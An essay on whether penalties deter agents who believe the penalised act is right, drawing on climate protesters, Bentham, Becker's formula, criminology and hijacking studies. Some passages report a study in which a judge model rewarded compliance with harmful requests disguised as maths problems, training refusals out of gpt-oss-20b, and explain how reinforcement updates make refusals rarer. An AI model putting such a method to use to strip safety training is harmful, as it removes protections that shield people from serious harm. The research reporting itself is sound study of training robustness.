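# Do penalties deter agents who think the penalised act is good?

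## What does it mean to penalise an agent for something it values?

A penalty is a disadvantage that someone with authority over an agent attaches to an act to make the act less common. Speeding fines, prison terms, school detentions and docked pay are all penalties. An agent is deterred when it refrains from an act because it expects a penalty. Most writing on deterrence is about agents who want something the act brings, such as burglars or tax evaders, and what penalty would make the act not worth doing. The question is harder when the agent thinks the act itself is good. Philosophers, economists, criminologists and psychologists have long argued about such people. Researchers who train AI systems now face a version of the same problem, because they use low scores to make behaviours rarer, sometimes including behaviours that earlier training instilled.

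A conscientious offender is someone who breaks a rule because they sincerely believe the act is right. An example would be a woman who sits down in a road with a dozen others to stop traffic because she believes the state of the climate makes it her duty. The police carry her off and a court fines her. Such cases are common enough. Berlin prosecutors received 5,681 proceedings connected with the German climate movement Letzte Generation (Last Generation) between January 2022 and October 2025, though almost half were discontinued, according to Global Voices' *When the right to protest remains, but demonstrating comes at a price* (2026). In Switzerland, the Federal Court upheld the convictions of Extinction Rebellion activists for coercion after road blockades in Zurich in 2020 and 2021, according to Blick's *Le recours de militants d'Extinction Rebellion rejeté* (2026).

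Not everyone who obstructs traffic in protest is, or remains, a conscientious offender. During Ireland's fuel protests of April 2026, a 51-year-old businessman spent an hour and a quarter on top of an oil tanker at a refinery. According to The Irish Times' *Fuel protester developed hypothermia on top of oil tanker, court hears* (2026), he later told the court that in hindsight his actions were a mistake. His solicitor was asking for leniency at the hearing, so his words are weak evidence of what he believed on the tanker. The judge fined him €1,500 and gave him a two-month suspended prison sentence. The woman in the road, by contrast, still thinks she was right, whether or not she pays.

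The other case is a language model. Its developers train it to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and then somebody trains it again with a scoring scheme that gives refusals low marks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released openly. They began with character training, which means training a model to hold the values and follow the rules of a written document. Theirs had five rules, one of them against helping anyone cause serious harm. Then they gave the model harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and a second AI model acting as judge rewarded compliant and comprehensive answers, so refusals stood to score badly. When the same requests came in their ordinary wording, the scoring penalised compliance instead. The researchers call the arrangement very contrived, but it makes clear exactly which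 act the scoring discouraged and where.

Most readers will think the model ought to refuse, but they will disagree about the protester. Calling something a penalty implies only that somebody with authority wants less of the act, and leaves open whether the act is right.

### Penalty, punishment and deterrence

"Penalty" is a broader term than "punishment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), legal punishment is intentionally burdensome and expresses society's condemnation, whereas a parking ticket may deter without expressing it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this distinction in 1965, and his "nonpunitive penalties" also included demotions and failing grades, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* recounts. An ordinary tax is neither a punishment nor a penalty, because the burden is incidental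 to raising money for roads and schools. A tax meant to cut smoking would count as a penalty on the definition used here.

Conscientious offenders often care a good deal about the condemnation. In 2019, French climate activists took down official portraits of President Macron from town halls. Global Voices reported that the activists called this a temporary "requisition" and the authorities called it theft. Two people could agree on the right size of the fine and still disagree about whether to call the act theft.

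Some philosophers hold that the state still punishes a prisoner who has grown comfortable in prison, because most people would find the treatment burdensome. Others hold that it is no punishment if he doesn't mind it. Deterrence depends less on whether the treatment counts as punishment than on whether the agent minds it. A treatment that the agent doesn't mind gives the agent no reason to hold back, and a protester who hopes for a public trial may even count part of the court's response as a gain.

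Deterrence is only one of the ways a penalty can reduce an act. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, presents deterrence as a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. Deterrence therefore depends on what people expect, and a protester can't be deterred by a fine she has never heard of. Incapacitation doesn't depend on the offender's choice. If the state locks the protester up for a month, she can't block roads that month, whatever she believes. Reform changes what she wants, whereas deterrence leaves her wanting to block the road but afraid to do it. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deterrence gives her a prudential reason to stop, while reform aims at her moral motives. Condemnation can contribute to deterrence, because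 people want to avoid shame, and to reform, because a public verdict might persuade her that she was wrong.

An observer who sees only that she has stopped cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the penalty had anything to do with it. The National Institute of Justice notes that offending falls steeply at about age 35. A long sentence may therefore hold people who were about to give up crime anyway, and their good conduct after release could be mistaken for deterrence. Similarly, a protester who stays home after her fine may have a new baby, or her movement may have changed its tactics.

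Criminologists also distinguish specific deterrence, the effect on the person who has already been penalised, from general deterrence, the effect of the threat on everybody else. The Irish suspended sentence is an example of specific deterrence, since the man goes to prison only if he offends again within 18 months. News coverage of the sentence may also deter other people who were thinking of climbing a tanker. A penalty can have one effect without the other. For example, a fine may deter a convinced protester's half-convinced friends even if she is undeterred and back on the road the next week.

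### Profit, conviction and learned preference

To say that an agent regards an act as beneficial can mean at least three things.

An agent can value an act because it makes or saves money. A haulier who dumps waste in a forest saves the disposal fee, and a fine takes money away from him. A large enough fine removes his reason for dumping, and how large it must be depends on the fee he saves and his chance of being fined.

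Valuing an act can mean judging it morally right. A climate protester who sits in the road gains nothing for herself and probably loses a day's pay. A fine doesn't change her reason for being there, because it has no bearing on whether climate change gives her a duty to protest. But it does give her a reason to stay away, which may be enough to keep her at home. She has rent to pay, and believing she ought to protest doesn't determine how much she will give up to do it.

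In an AI model, valuing something can mean having a learned preference, which is a stable tendency to choose one kind of outcome over another. Calling this a preference doesn't imply that the model has feelings. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to have two preferences that were easy to measure. One was for six cheeses common in America over six European ones. The other was for America, which they tested by having the model choose between American and foreign companies. Before training, gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the American cheeses or companies. After training, the models chose them almost every time.

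The researchers also asked the models for their reasons. If a model's document presented its rules as binding because the document assigned them, the model cited the document. If the document derived the other rules from loyalty to America, the model cited American interests. Training produced these explanations along with the choices, so even an appeal to American interests doesn't settle whether the model judges its choices to be right, as the protester does.

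Because of these differences, one answer may not fit all three. A fine can cancel the haulier's reason for acting, but it leaves the protester's reason in place and adds a reason against acting. A low score in training need not give the model any reason, since the training procedure directly changes how likely the model is to respond in a given way. Real cases also mix the first two senses. A lorry driver who blocks a refinery over fuel prices may expect cheaper diesel and also think that he is standing up for his neighbours. A fine larger than what he expects to save on diesel doesn't remove his second reason.

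### How a low reward works as a penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores. Given an input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and then draws one according to those probabilities, so the same input can get different replies. The probabilities for all inputs together are the model's policy. They depend on the model's parameters, which are its billions of adjustable numbers.

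In each round, the training program gives the model a new input and draws one or more responses. A grader gives each response a number, called the reward. The grader may be a person, test code or, as in the experiment above, another AI model. The program then compares each reward with a baseline, which is roughly the reward the model would usually get on that input. Finally, the program makes a small change to the model's parameters, called an update, that makes responses that scored above the baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

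For each response, the program moves the parameters in the direction that would raise that response's probability fastest, by an amount proportional to *r* − *b*, where *r* is the reward and *b* is the baseline. If *r* − *b* is negative, it moves them the opposite way. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of responses to the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline. It also divides *r* − *b* by the spread of the rewards, which alters the size of the change but not its direction. Khursheed and colleagues used GRPO for the stage of character training in which a judge rewarded their models for following the document.

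Suppose a model receives a harmful request disguised as a maths problem and produces four responses, which the grader scores as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. A full answer: 0.9
2. A shorter but usable answer: 0.7
3. A vague answer full of warnings: 0.5
4. A refusal: 0.3

The average is 0.6, so the gaps are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The grader gave the refusal a positive number and deducted nothing, yet the update makes refusing less likely. Suppose the model can give only these four responses and each starts at 25%. In the simplest version of the update, with a step size of one, the program multiplies each probability by *e* raised to the power of its gap, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. The full answer rises to about 33% and the refusal drops to about 18%.

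A training penalty is a reward below the baseline, here the average of the four scores, and it makes the response that received it less likely. The reward's sign doesn't determine whether it is a penalty. If the grader added 10 to all four scores, nothing would change, because the average would also rise by 10. The same 0.3 would have made refusals more common if the other three responses had scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, because the average would then have been 0.2.

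Human penalties work in a similar way. If a city charged every resident €200 whether or not they blocked a road, the charge would deter no one. A charge can deter a protester only if it is higher for sitting in the road than for staying at home.

Two features have no such obvious counterpart in a courtroom. First, the baseline moves as the model learns. After the update above, the model's average reward is about 0.65, so the next refusal falls 0.35 below the average, compared with 0.3 for the first, although the grader's scoring hasn't changed. Second, the method can only make refusals rarer on an input if the model sometimes does something else there, or if some refusals score worse than others. If all four responses had been refusals, each scoring 0.3, every gap would have been zero and the update would have done nothing.

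### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a penalty makes an act rarer can depend on which situations one counts. In a version of the experiment without character training, the share of maths-rewritten requests that gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The share barely moved for the same kind of request in ordinary wording, so refusing became rare only when requests were rewritten as maths. Similarly, a heavy fine for blocking motorways might stop people from blocking them without changing how often they block city streets.

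An agent's conduct under threat of a penalty is a poor guide to whether it still values the act. One can ask the protester, or watch what she does where no fine applies, such as whether she gives money to the people still sitting in the road. With a model, one can test choices that the new rewards did not target. Khursheed and colleagues found that the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived further training, while the preference for America often faded. It faded even in runs whose rewards did not oppose the document's rules, so a preference can fade without anyone penalising it.

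*Does the act return when the penalty is gone?* If only fear of the fine kept the protester at home, repealing the fine should bring her back, unless her group has dissolved or she has lost the habit. If she was kept away by being jailed, she is just as ready to return on the day of her release. If she has come to think blockades wrong, repeal makes no difference. For a model, it is less clear what removing the penalty would mean. Once training ends, nobody need score its responses, but the parameters keep the changes that scoring made, so the refusals do not come back merely because the low rewards have stopped. To find out whether any of the old tendency remains, researchers have to change the input, for example by dropping the maths wording, or train the model again under different rewards and see how quickly the refusals return.

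## How large must a penalty be to outweigh the agent's gain?

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham based a rule for legislators on the same kind of comparison as the haulier's, between the fee he saves and the fine he expects. The rule requires a punishment large enough to outweigh the profit of the offence. If the punishment is smaller, people will offend anyway and the suffering it causes is wasted. It is the first of thirteen rules in the chapter *Of the Proportion between Punishments and Offences* in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789).

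Bentham uses "profit" broadly, to cover any pleasure or advantage that a person expects from satisfying the desire behind the act. He also describes the profit as the motive that pushes a person towards the offence, and the expected punishment as the motive that holds her back. Even if the climate protester expects no advantage for herself, her motive counts as profit in this second sense, and the stronger it is, the larger the punishment has to be.

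In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham argues that a stronger temptation calls for a heavier punishment. Some writers of his time held that it calls for a lighter one, because a strongly tempted offender is less to blame. Bentham grants that they may be right about blame, but he thinks a punishment too small to deter is no kindness, and he compares it to a surgeon sparing a patient some pain by only half curing him. He would still let judges reduce the sentence where the temptation shows a good heart, as when a father steals bread for his starving family.

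Sverdlik (2019), in *Bentham on Temptation and Deterrence*, finds three mistakes in Bentham's reply, one of them about timing. Bentham argues that the law must deter everyone it can. But a court sentences people whom the threat has already failed to deter, and what would produce the most happiness at that point is a separate question. The protester's motive is strong, which is a reason to threaten a heavier penalty, but it is also benevolent, which is a reason to impose a lighter one. If judges are regularly lenient with people like her, the next protester will expect leniency, and the threat will be weaker.

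### Bentham's useless punishments

Bentham's *The Rationale of Punishment* lists six kinds of case in which even a heavier punishment must fail to prevent the act. The legislature may have passed the law after the act, or never made it known. The offender may be a small child, insane or drunk, or may not realise that the law covers what he is about to do. He may have no control over his body. In the last case, he knows the law and would normally obey it, but some "opposite cause" influences his will more strongly.

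Bentham's examples of an opposite cause are physical danger and threatened mischief. If gunmen threaten to shoot a man unless he drives their getaway car, the prospect of prison won't stop him. Neither example involves a moral conviction, but a conviction could have the same effect if a protester dreads betraying her duty more than she dreads anything a court might do to her.

If the agent's motive is merely strong, Bentham's first rule calls for a larger penalty. If it is an opposite cause that no penalty can overcome, he would not punish her, because the punishment would hurt her without preventing anything. He also thought that instruction could sometimes replace punishment with less harm. To decide which case applies, we need to know how large a penalty would outweigh her motive and whether anybody can impose one that large.

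### Becker's formula

The economist Gary Becker gave the comparison its standard modern form in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). He assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Utility measures how much a person wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

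An offence in this model has two possible outcomes. With probability *p*, the authorities catch and convict the offender, who keeps the gain *Y* but loses the penalty *f*. With probability 1 − *p*, he keeps *Y* and loses nothing. His expected utility is therefore

EU = *p*·U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·U(*Y*).

Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) quotes this formula and describes *Y* as the money value of the gain. Becker himself counts psychic income as well as money, so *Y* can include the thrill of a theft or the satisfaction of doing one's duty.

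The simplest agent is risk-neutral, which means that he cares only about the average result. For him a certain loss of €50 is exactly as bad as an even chance of losing €100. His utility can then equal the amount itself, U(*x*) = *x*, and the formula becomes

EU = *p*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*Y* = *Y* − *pf*.

Let *b* be the agent's gain from the offence beyond what he could get from his next best option, *p* the probability of punishment, and *f* the size of the penalty. The penalty deters him only if the expected penalty, *pf*, is larger than *b*, so *f* must be larger than *b*/*p*. Bentham supposed a crime worth £10 and an even chance of punishment, and concluded that the punishment had to rise to £20 to equal the profit.

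Suppose dumping a load of waste saves a haulier €100 and the fine is €400. If his chance of being fined is 0.2, the expected fine is €80 and he keeps dumping. If the chance is 0.3, the expected fine is €120 and he stops.

The lorry driver blocks a refinery for two reasons. Suppose the cheaper diesel is worth €100 to him and he would give up as much as €1,000 to stand up for his neighbours. His total gain, *b*, is then €1,100. If his chance of being fined is 0.3, the fine must exceed €1,100/0.3, or about €3,667, to deter him. The table shows the amount the fine must exceed to deter each man at different chances of being fined.

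| Gain to the agent | Chance 0.2 | Chance 0.3 | Chance 0.6 | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 (money only) | €500 | €333 | €167 | €100 |
| €1,100 (money and €1,000 of moral value) | €5,500 | €3,667 | €1,833 | €1,100 |

The moral value has made the necessary fine eleven times as large at every chance. Nothing else about the calculation has changed, which is both the attraction of the model and a reason to be suspicious of it. Putting €1,000 on the driver's sense of duty assumes that duty and money belong on one scale and that he adds them up. (For an AI model in training the calculation is different again.)

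The formula also holds only if the offender keeps his gain when the court fines him. If the court took back the haulier's €100 as well as fining him, a fine of about €233 would be enough when the chance of being fined is 0.3. The court cannot take back the moral part of the driver's gain, because by the time of the hearing he has already blocked the refinery and done what he thought was right.

### When no penalty is large enough

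In principle the authorities can outweigh any finite gain by raising *f*, but in practice there is a limit to what they can take. If the driver has only €2,000, no fine can cost him more than that, so with a 0.3 chance of being fined, the largest expected penalty is €600. That is well above the haulier's gain of €100 but well below the driver's €1,100. Prison raises the maximum penalty, since most people would pay a lot to avoid a year inside, but there is still a limit to what a state is able or willing to impose.

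Bentham criticised laws that fix the punishment for a crime even when the profit from it can exceed that punishment. His example was Anglo-Saxon law, which set a fine of 200 shillings for killing a peasant, 1,200 for a nobleman and 7,200 for the king. He pointed out that an heir to the throne could kill the king and pay the fine to himself. Bentham thought the laws of his own day kept making the same mistake. When someone strongly believes that an act is good, its value to them may exceed the fixed punishment from the start.

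The maximum usable penalty is lower still because worse acts need harsher penalties. The difference between the penalties provides what economists call marginal deterrence, which keeps someone who will commit one offence from committing a worse one. Stigler's example is that a thief who will lose his hand for stealing five dollars might as well take $5,000. Bentham made the same point about a man who is punished no more for ten blows than for five, since no added penalty deters him from the last five. Bentham also warned that thieves who face the same punishment for theft as for theft and murder have a motive to kill, since killing makes the theft easier and their escape more likely.

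This limit is especially a problem with agents who have a large *b*, because they may value the worse act even more. Suppose the driver can now afford any fine, but the law caps fines at €4,000. Blocking the refinery is still worth €1,100 to him, but wrecking its pumps would be worth €1,600 because it would put more pressure on the government. The chance of a fine is 0.3 for both acts, and the fine for wrecking the pumps is the maximum.

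If the fine for a blockade is €1,000, the agent expects to come out €800 ahead by blocking the refinery and €400 ahead by wrecking the pumps, so he blocks the refinery. Parliament then raises the fine for blockades to €3,700. He now expects to lose €10 by a blockade but still gain €400 by sabotage, so he wrecks the pumps instead. He switches as soon as the fine for a blockade passes about €2,333. The higher fine prevents the blockade but makes things worse overall because it leads him to sabotage.

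The numbers are invented, and many protesters would never consider sabotage, often because the convictions that led them to block the road also rule it out. But where protesters would consider it, the authorities have to deter it too. A fine above €5,333 would do that, but the law in the example caps fines at €4,000. The police could instead work harder on sabotage cases, since a chance of punishment above 0.4 would be enough at the maximum fine. Stigler expected states to do something like this, pursuing offenders more tenaciously for larger crimes.

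The hardest case is an agent for whom the act is a sacred value, meaning one she refuses to exchange for money or other material goods. No finite *b* represents this refusal, so no finite penalty outweighs it. Bentham, thinking of people's virtue, hoped that the saying "every man has his price" was false, but a legislator who relies on penalties alone needs it to be true. Still, an agent who refuses any price may be deterrable. A protester who would turn down any sum to stay at home might stay there to avoid prison, because she also has a duty to look after her children.

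### Certainty and severity

A risk-neutral agent treats a 0.3 chance of losing €400 the same as a 0.1 chance of losing €1,200, because the expected penalty is €120 in both cases. If people were risk-neutral, governments would have a strong reason to prefer heavy penalties to frequent ones. As Stigler observes, catching more offenders costs money, whereas the state can often increase a punishment without spending more.

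For an agent who dislikes risk, severity should matter even more. Suppose that he owns €1,000 and that his utility is the square root of what he owns, so each further euro matters less to him the richer he is. Obeying the law gives him a utility of √1,000, or about 31.62. If he commits an offence that brings in €100 and carries a 0.2 chance of a €400 fine, his expected utility is 0.2·√700 + 0.8·√1,100, or about 31.82, so he offends. If the state halves the chance and doubles the fine, the expected fine is still €80, but his expected utility from offending drops to 0.1·√300 + 0.9·√1,100, or about 31.58, so he obeys. Within the model, certainty can matter more than severity only to people who like taking risks.

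The evidence about crime favours making punishment more certain over making it more severe. *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (Sverdlik, 2025) explains that Bentham had no data on how much crime any punishment prevents, so he reasoned from general ideas about psychology. Criminologists now have a good deal of data. The US National Institute of Justice, summarising a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the chance of being caught deters people far more than even a very harsh punishment does. Short and moderate prison sentences may deter, but making long sentences longer adds very little deterrence.

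Criminals might simply like risk, but one more ordinary explanation is that they know little about the sentences for particular crimes and are more likely to notice a police officer on the corner. The National Institute of Justice gives this ignorance as part of the reason why severity deters so little. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham distinguishes a punishment's real value, which is the harm it does, from its apparent value, which is what influences conduct. If Parliament doubles the sentence for burglary and no burglar hears about it, the punishment does more harm without deterring more burglars.

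Delay may also matter. Bentham thought that distant punishments have less force, and the tenth year of a prison sentence is at least nine years away when a burglar decides whether to break in.

In Becker's formula, *p* is the chance of being caught and convicted, so a higher conviction rate is as useful as a higher arrest rate. But the National Institute of Justice finds no evidence that deterrence increases with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment. Its conclusion about "certainty" therefore concerns the chance of getting caught. Perhaps arrest is itself much of the penalty for many offenders, because it brings shame and trouble at work whatever the court decides.

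More certain arrest won't necessarily deter a convinced protester, because a probability can't exceed one and so *pf* can never be larger than *f*. With a fine of €400, the haulier stops once his chance of being fined passes 0.25, but the driver, whose *b* is €1,100, doesn't stop even if the fine is certain. Greater certainty can lower the fine needed to deter him from €3,667 to €1,100, but no further. Any further deterrence has to come from severity, for which the evidence is weakest.

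Protesters of this kind often already face a high chance of being caught. Someone who sits down in a busy road in daylight isn't trying to escape notice, so more patrols would hardly change that chance. Her chance of being convicted may have plenty of room to rise, since Berlin prosecutors discontinued almost half of the Letzte Generation proceedings. A rise would increase *p* in Becker's formula, although evidence from ordinary crime gives little reason to expect that increasing it at that stage would deter much more. It is also unclear how far evidence about burglars applies to her. If she looked up the usual fine before setting out, the fine can't have a weaker effect on her because she doesn't know about it.

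Extra convictions deter only if the people convicted are guilty. Stigler points out that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because it reduces the difference in expected punishment between offending and obeying. If the haulier has a 0.3 chance of a €400 fine when he dumps and a 0.1 chance when he doesn't, dumping adds only 0.2 to his risk. This raises his expected fine by only €80, so he goes back to dumping.

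### Being undeterred and valuing the act more

When a penalty fails, the formula gives only a minimum for how much the offender valued the act, so he may not have wanted it very badly. If a risk-neutral driver believes he has a 0.3 chance of a €400 fine and blocks the refinery anyway, the blockade is worth more than €120 to him, but that could mean €130 or €13,000. Even this minimum depends on what he believes about *p* and *f*. If he thinks nobody ever gets fined, we can infer almost nothing from his persistence about how much he values the blockade.

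Experiments suggest that wrong beliefs of this sort are common. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) had volunteers play a game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. Clicking on one of the planets could also bring pirates, who stole points. Some players learned to click only on the safe planet, while others kept clicking on both and losing points. The two groups liked winning and disliked losing about equally, but the second group had not worked out which of their actions brought the pirates. An earlier experiment on rats, reported by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, led to the same conclusion. The rats that failed to avoid punishment were neither indifferent to it nor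 unusually keen on the reward.

A follow-up, *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), tested the effect of telling players which action causes the losses. It pooled three experiments with 404 players, judging by the reported statistics, and the players fell into three groups.

- About 104 learned from experience. They clicked less on the punished option and more on the safe one.
- About 191 avoided the punished option only after the experimenters had explained the connection.
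- About 109 did not avoid it even then.

Of the roughly 300 people whom experience had not deterred, nearly two thirds changed their behaviour once somebody told them what was causing their losses. They had not been lazy or bored. All three groups clicked about 47 times a minute before the punishments began, and the people who kept clicking on both options worked at least as hard as those who switched, for fewer points.

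The people who kept choosing the punished option after the explanation did not seem to value it more than the others did. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (2025) found no difference between the groups in how they valued the outcomes, and no sign that the persistent players were acting out of habit. These players could accurately report how they had divided their clicks, but they mistakenly described that division as the best way to maximise their points.

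These experiments were games played for points, and the experimenters deliberately left players to discover the rule themselves. A protester whom the police carry off the road knows which of her acts led to the arrest. So the experiments don't show that convinced offenders are confused, but they do show that persistence under punishment isn't enough to establish an unusual desire for the act, since people with ordinary desires persist too.

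The protester may also know exactly what the fine is and hardly feel it. Bentham observed that a sum which would ruin a poor man might go unnoticed by a rich one. Similarly, a €400 fine costs the protester nothing if her movement pays it, so an onlooker can't conclude from her protest that she cares about the climate more than €400. A much smaller fine paid out of her own wages might have kept her at home.

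## Do people who act from conviction respond to penalties?

Most people who walk past a jeweller's window never think of robbing the shop, so they don't weigh the likely takings against the likely sentence. The criminologist Per-Olof Wikström made this a starting point of situational action theory, in which rule-breaking has two stages. A person first sees certain acts as things he might do, and then chooses among them. According to the University of Cambridge's statement of the theory, someone who doesn't see a crime as an option hasn't decided against it. Threats matter only at the stage of choice, so even a huge penalty can't make such a person more law-abiding.

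People choose either from habit or after deliberation, and someone acting from habit sees only one real option. A threat should therefore have the most effect on people who see the crime as an option and are deciding whether to commit it. Research on shoplifting, theft from cars, vandalism and assault among young people in Peterborough, England, gives the theory some support.

In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson studied people's intentions to commit four kinds of corporate crime. When people had strong moral objections to the crime, what they stood to gain or lose made almost no difference to their intentions. Threats of both legal and informal penalties deterred people whose objections were weak. The study measured only stated intentions, and people may behave differently when real money is at stake.

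Both findings compare people who think an act is wrong with people who don't much care. A climate protester who thinks she has a duty to block the road fits neither group, but a scale from "very wrong" to "not wrong at all" would put her at the same end as a haulier who dumps waste without qualms. This matters a great deal in research on political crime, though hardly at all in research on corporate crime, because few executives think they have a duty to defraud anyone. If a survey showed that fines deter people who have no moral objection to road blockades, the whole effect might come from those who don't care either way.

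The fine is redundant for someone who thinks blockades are wrong. Someone who is indifferent treats it as one cost among others, as Becker's formula says. What situational action theory implies about the convinced protester is less clear. She sees the blockade as an option, so a threat can in principle affect her. But she may not see staying at home as an option, if abandoning the protest is as unthinkable to her as robbing the jeweller is to most people. In that case the fine would be as irrelevant to her as it is to someone who would never sit in a road. This extends the theory beyond its usual application to ordinary crime, although *Violence as Situational Action* (Wikström and Treiber, 2009) mentions earlier work that applied it to terrorism as a form of moral action.

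A large enough penalty might still deter her. Eifler's *Social Mechanisms in Norm-relevant Situations* contrasts two predictions about this in a study of people who find lost property and could keep it. According to the "high-cost/low-cost hypothesis", people follow their moral principles when little is at stake and respond to penalties when a lot is at stake. According to situational action theory, penalties affect only people with weak moral principles, even when the stakes are high. Applied to the protester, the first view implies that she will follow her conscience when the penalty is a €50 fine but probably not when it is three years in prison. The second implies that she will follow her conscience in both cases if her principles are strong enough.

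### Evidence from political violence

Much of the field evidence on people who break the law out of conviction comes from studies of terrorism. Terrorism is far more serious than sitting in a road, and these studies are relevant here only because many of the people in them thought they were right.

Many experts have thought threats useless against people who act from conviction. Among the examples in Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* (2024) is President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy, which said that traditional deterrence would not work against a terrorist enemy. Few researchers had tested this view. The criminologist Gary LaFree said that of about 20,000 studies of terrorism produced since September 2001, only seven had tried to test whether government strategies work (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2006).

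Such tests are hard to interpret. If attacks fall after a new measure, the attackers may be afraid, they may be in prison, or they may have switched to other targets or methods, which criminologists call displacement. Attacks may also rise because the measure angers people. LaFree and Freilich (2015), in *Criminology Theory and Terrorism*, therefore treat deterrence, incapacitation and backlash as separate possible effects. To show how people who act from conviction respond, a study also needs some way to identify them.

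### Hijackers with a cause

Hijackings allow a nearly direct comparison, because people who hijacked planes for money, for a ride to Cuba and for political causes all faced the same kinds of security measures. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed 826 attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985 and classed 123 of them as terrorist.

The researchers studied measures introduced over two and a half years. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970. In January 1972, the US aviation authority ordered tighter screening of passengers and baggage. In January and February 1973, US airports installed metal detectors, the authority required police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Because the 1973 changes came so close together, the researchers could not separate their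 effects and treated the changes as one package.

The researchers counted the days from each attempt to the next and fitted a Cox proportional hazard model:

h(*Y*) = λ₀(*Y*) · exp(β₁·Policies + β₂·Purpose + β₃·Context)

The hazard, h(*Y*), is roughly the chance that the next attempt comes on day *Y*, given that it hasn't come already. The model starts from a baseline hazard, λ₀, and adjusts it for the policies in force, the hijacker's purpose and circumstances such as the year. A coefficient of β multiplies the hazard by *e* to the power β. For example, a coefficient of −0.996 cuts the hazard by about 63%.

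The table shows the estimates for the 1973 package. The percentages and ranges follow from the coefficients and standard errors that the researchers published.

| Hijackings | Number | Coefficient | Change in hazard | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not terrorist | 700 | −0.996 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 | −47% | −76% to +17% |
| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
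| From other countries | 556 | −0.653 | −48% | −65% to −22% |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings but had no impact on terrorist ones, but their estimates are too imprecise to show that terrorist hijackings were unaffected. The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by almost half, but there were so few of them that the true effect could be much larger or zero. On their one-sided test, a fall this big would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The difference between the effects on terrorist and other hijackings could easily be chance too (z = 0.78), and they call this support for their hypothesis weak. The estimates for the two earlier measures are even less precise. Terrorist hijackings fell by 64% after the tighter screening and more than doubled after the Cuban law, but neither change is statistically distinguishable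 from zero.

The departure airports may also explain the gap. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new rules applied at once, whereas most other countries introduced metal detectors gradually. Terrorist hijackings fell by 47%, almost the same as the 48% fall in all hijackings from airports outside the United States. So the terrorists may have been harder to deter, or they may just have boarded at airports with weaker security.

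It is also unclear how much of any fall in hijackings was due to deterrence. A metal detector can stop a man with a gun whether or not he is afraid of prison. The official records used in the study counted only hijackers who got past the security gate, so they left out people caught at the detector as well as people who were deterred from trying. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate deterrence from prevention.

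The Cuban law is closer to a pure penalty, because it didn't stop anyone from boarding a plane. The hazard of a hijacking to Cuba fell by about 34% after the law. But the law also reduced what some hijackers stood to gain, since those who wanted to start a new life in Havana could no longer expect to get one. Dugan and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist William Landes, who linked longer sentences to fewer hijackings, mainly of American planes, between 1961 and 1976. Neither result is much evidence about conviction, because a large share of hijackers in those years wanted transport or money.

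The researchers inferred motive from what the hijackers demanded. They called a hijacking terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands, which is a reasonable but crude test. When three members of the Black Panther Party hijacked a plane to Havana in November 1972 and demanded $2 million, the researchers counted the case as terrorism, extortion and transport to Cuba. They put hijackers who wanted political asylum in a residual category with robbers and the mentally unstable, so these hijackers counted as non-terrorist even if they were sure they had a right to flee.

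People with a cause may also see different outcomes as drawbacks. Officials recorded a hijacking as successful if the hijackers reached their destination and were not immediately arrested or killed. A run of such successes led to more attempts by ordinary hijackers but not by terrorists. Someone who hijacks a plane to draw attention to a cause can get that attention in prison, so they might see arrest as a drawback, part of the plan, or both.

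### British measures in Northern Ireland

In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) used the same kind of model on attacks between 1969 and 1992. They asked whether the risk of a new attack fell after each of six British measures, which would support deterrence, or rose, which would support what they call backlash.

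The risk of attacks by Irish Republicans fell after only one of the six measures, Operation Motorman, a military surge of more than 30,000 troops. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, attacks became more likely after three others: internment, under which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects; the policy of treating jailed terrorists as criminals instead of political prisoners, which went together with handing responsibility for security to the local police; and the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The remaining two made no apparent difference.

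Few of these measures were penalties in the ordinary sense, so the results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they look. Internment was at least partly an attempt to incapacitate suspects by taking them off the streets. The change in prisoners' status affected how the state described their acts more than how long they spent in prison. This resembles the French dispute over whether taking down a portrait is theft or a "requisition". Motorman's thirty thousand soldiers made attacks riskier for the attacker, but they also made it harder to move weapons, so some attacks may have stopped because they had become impossible.

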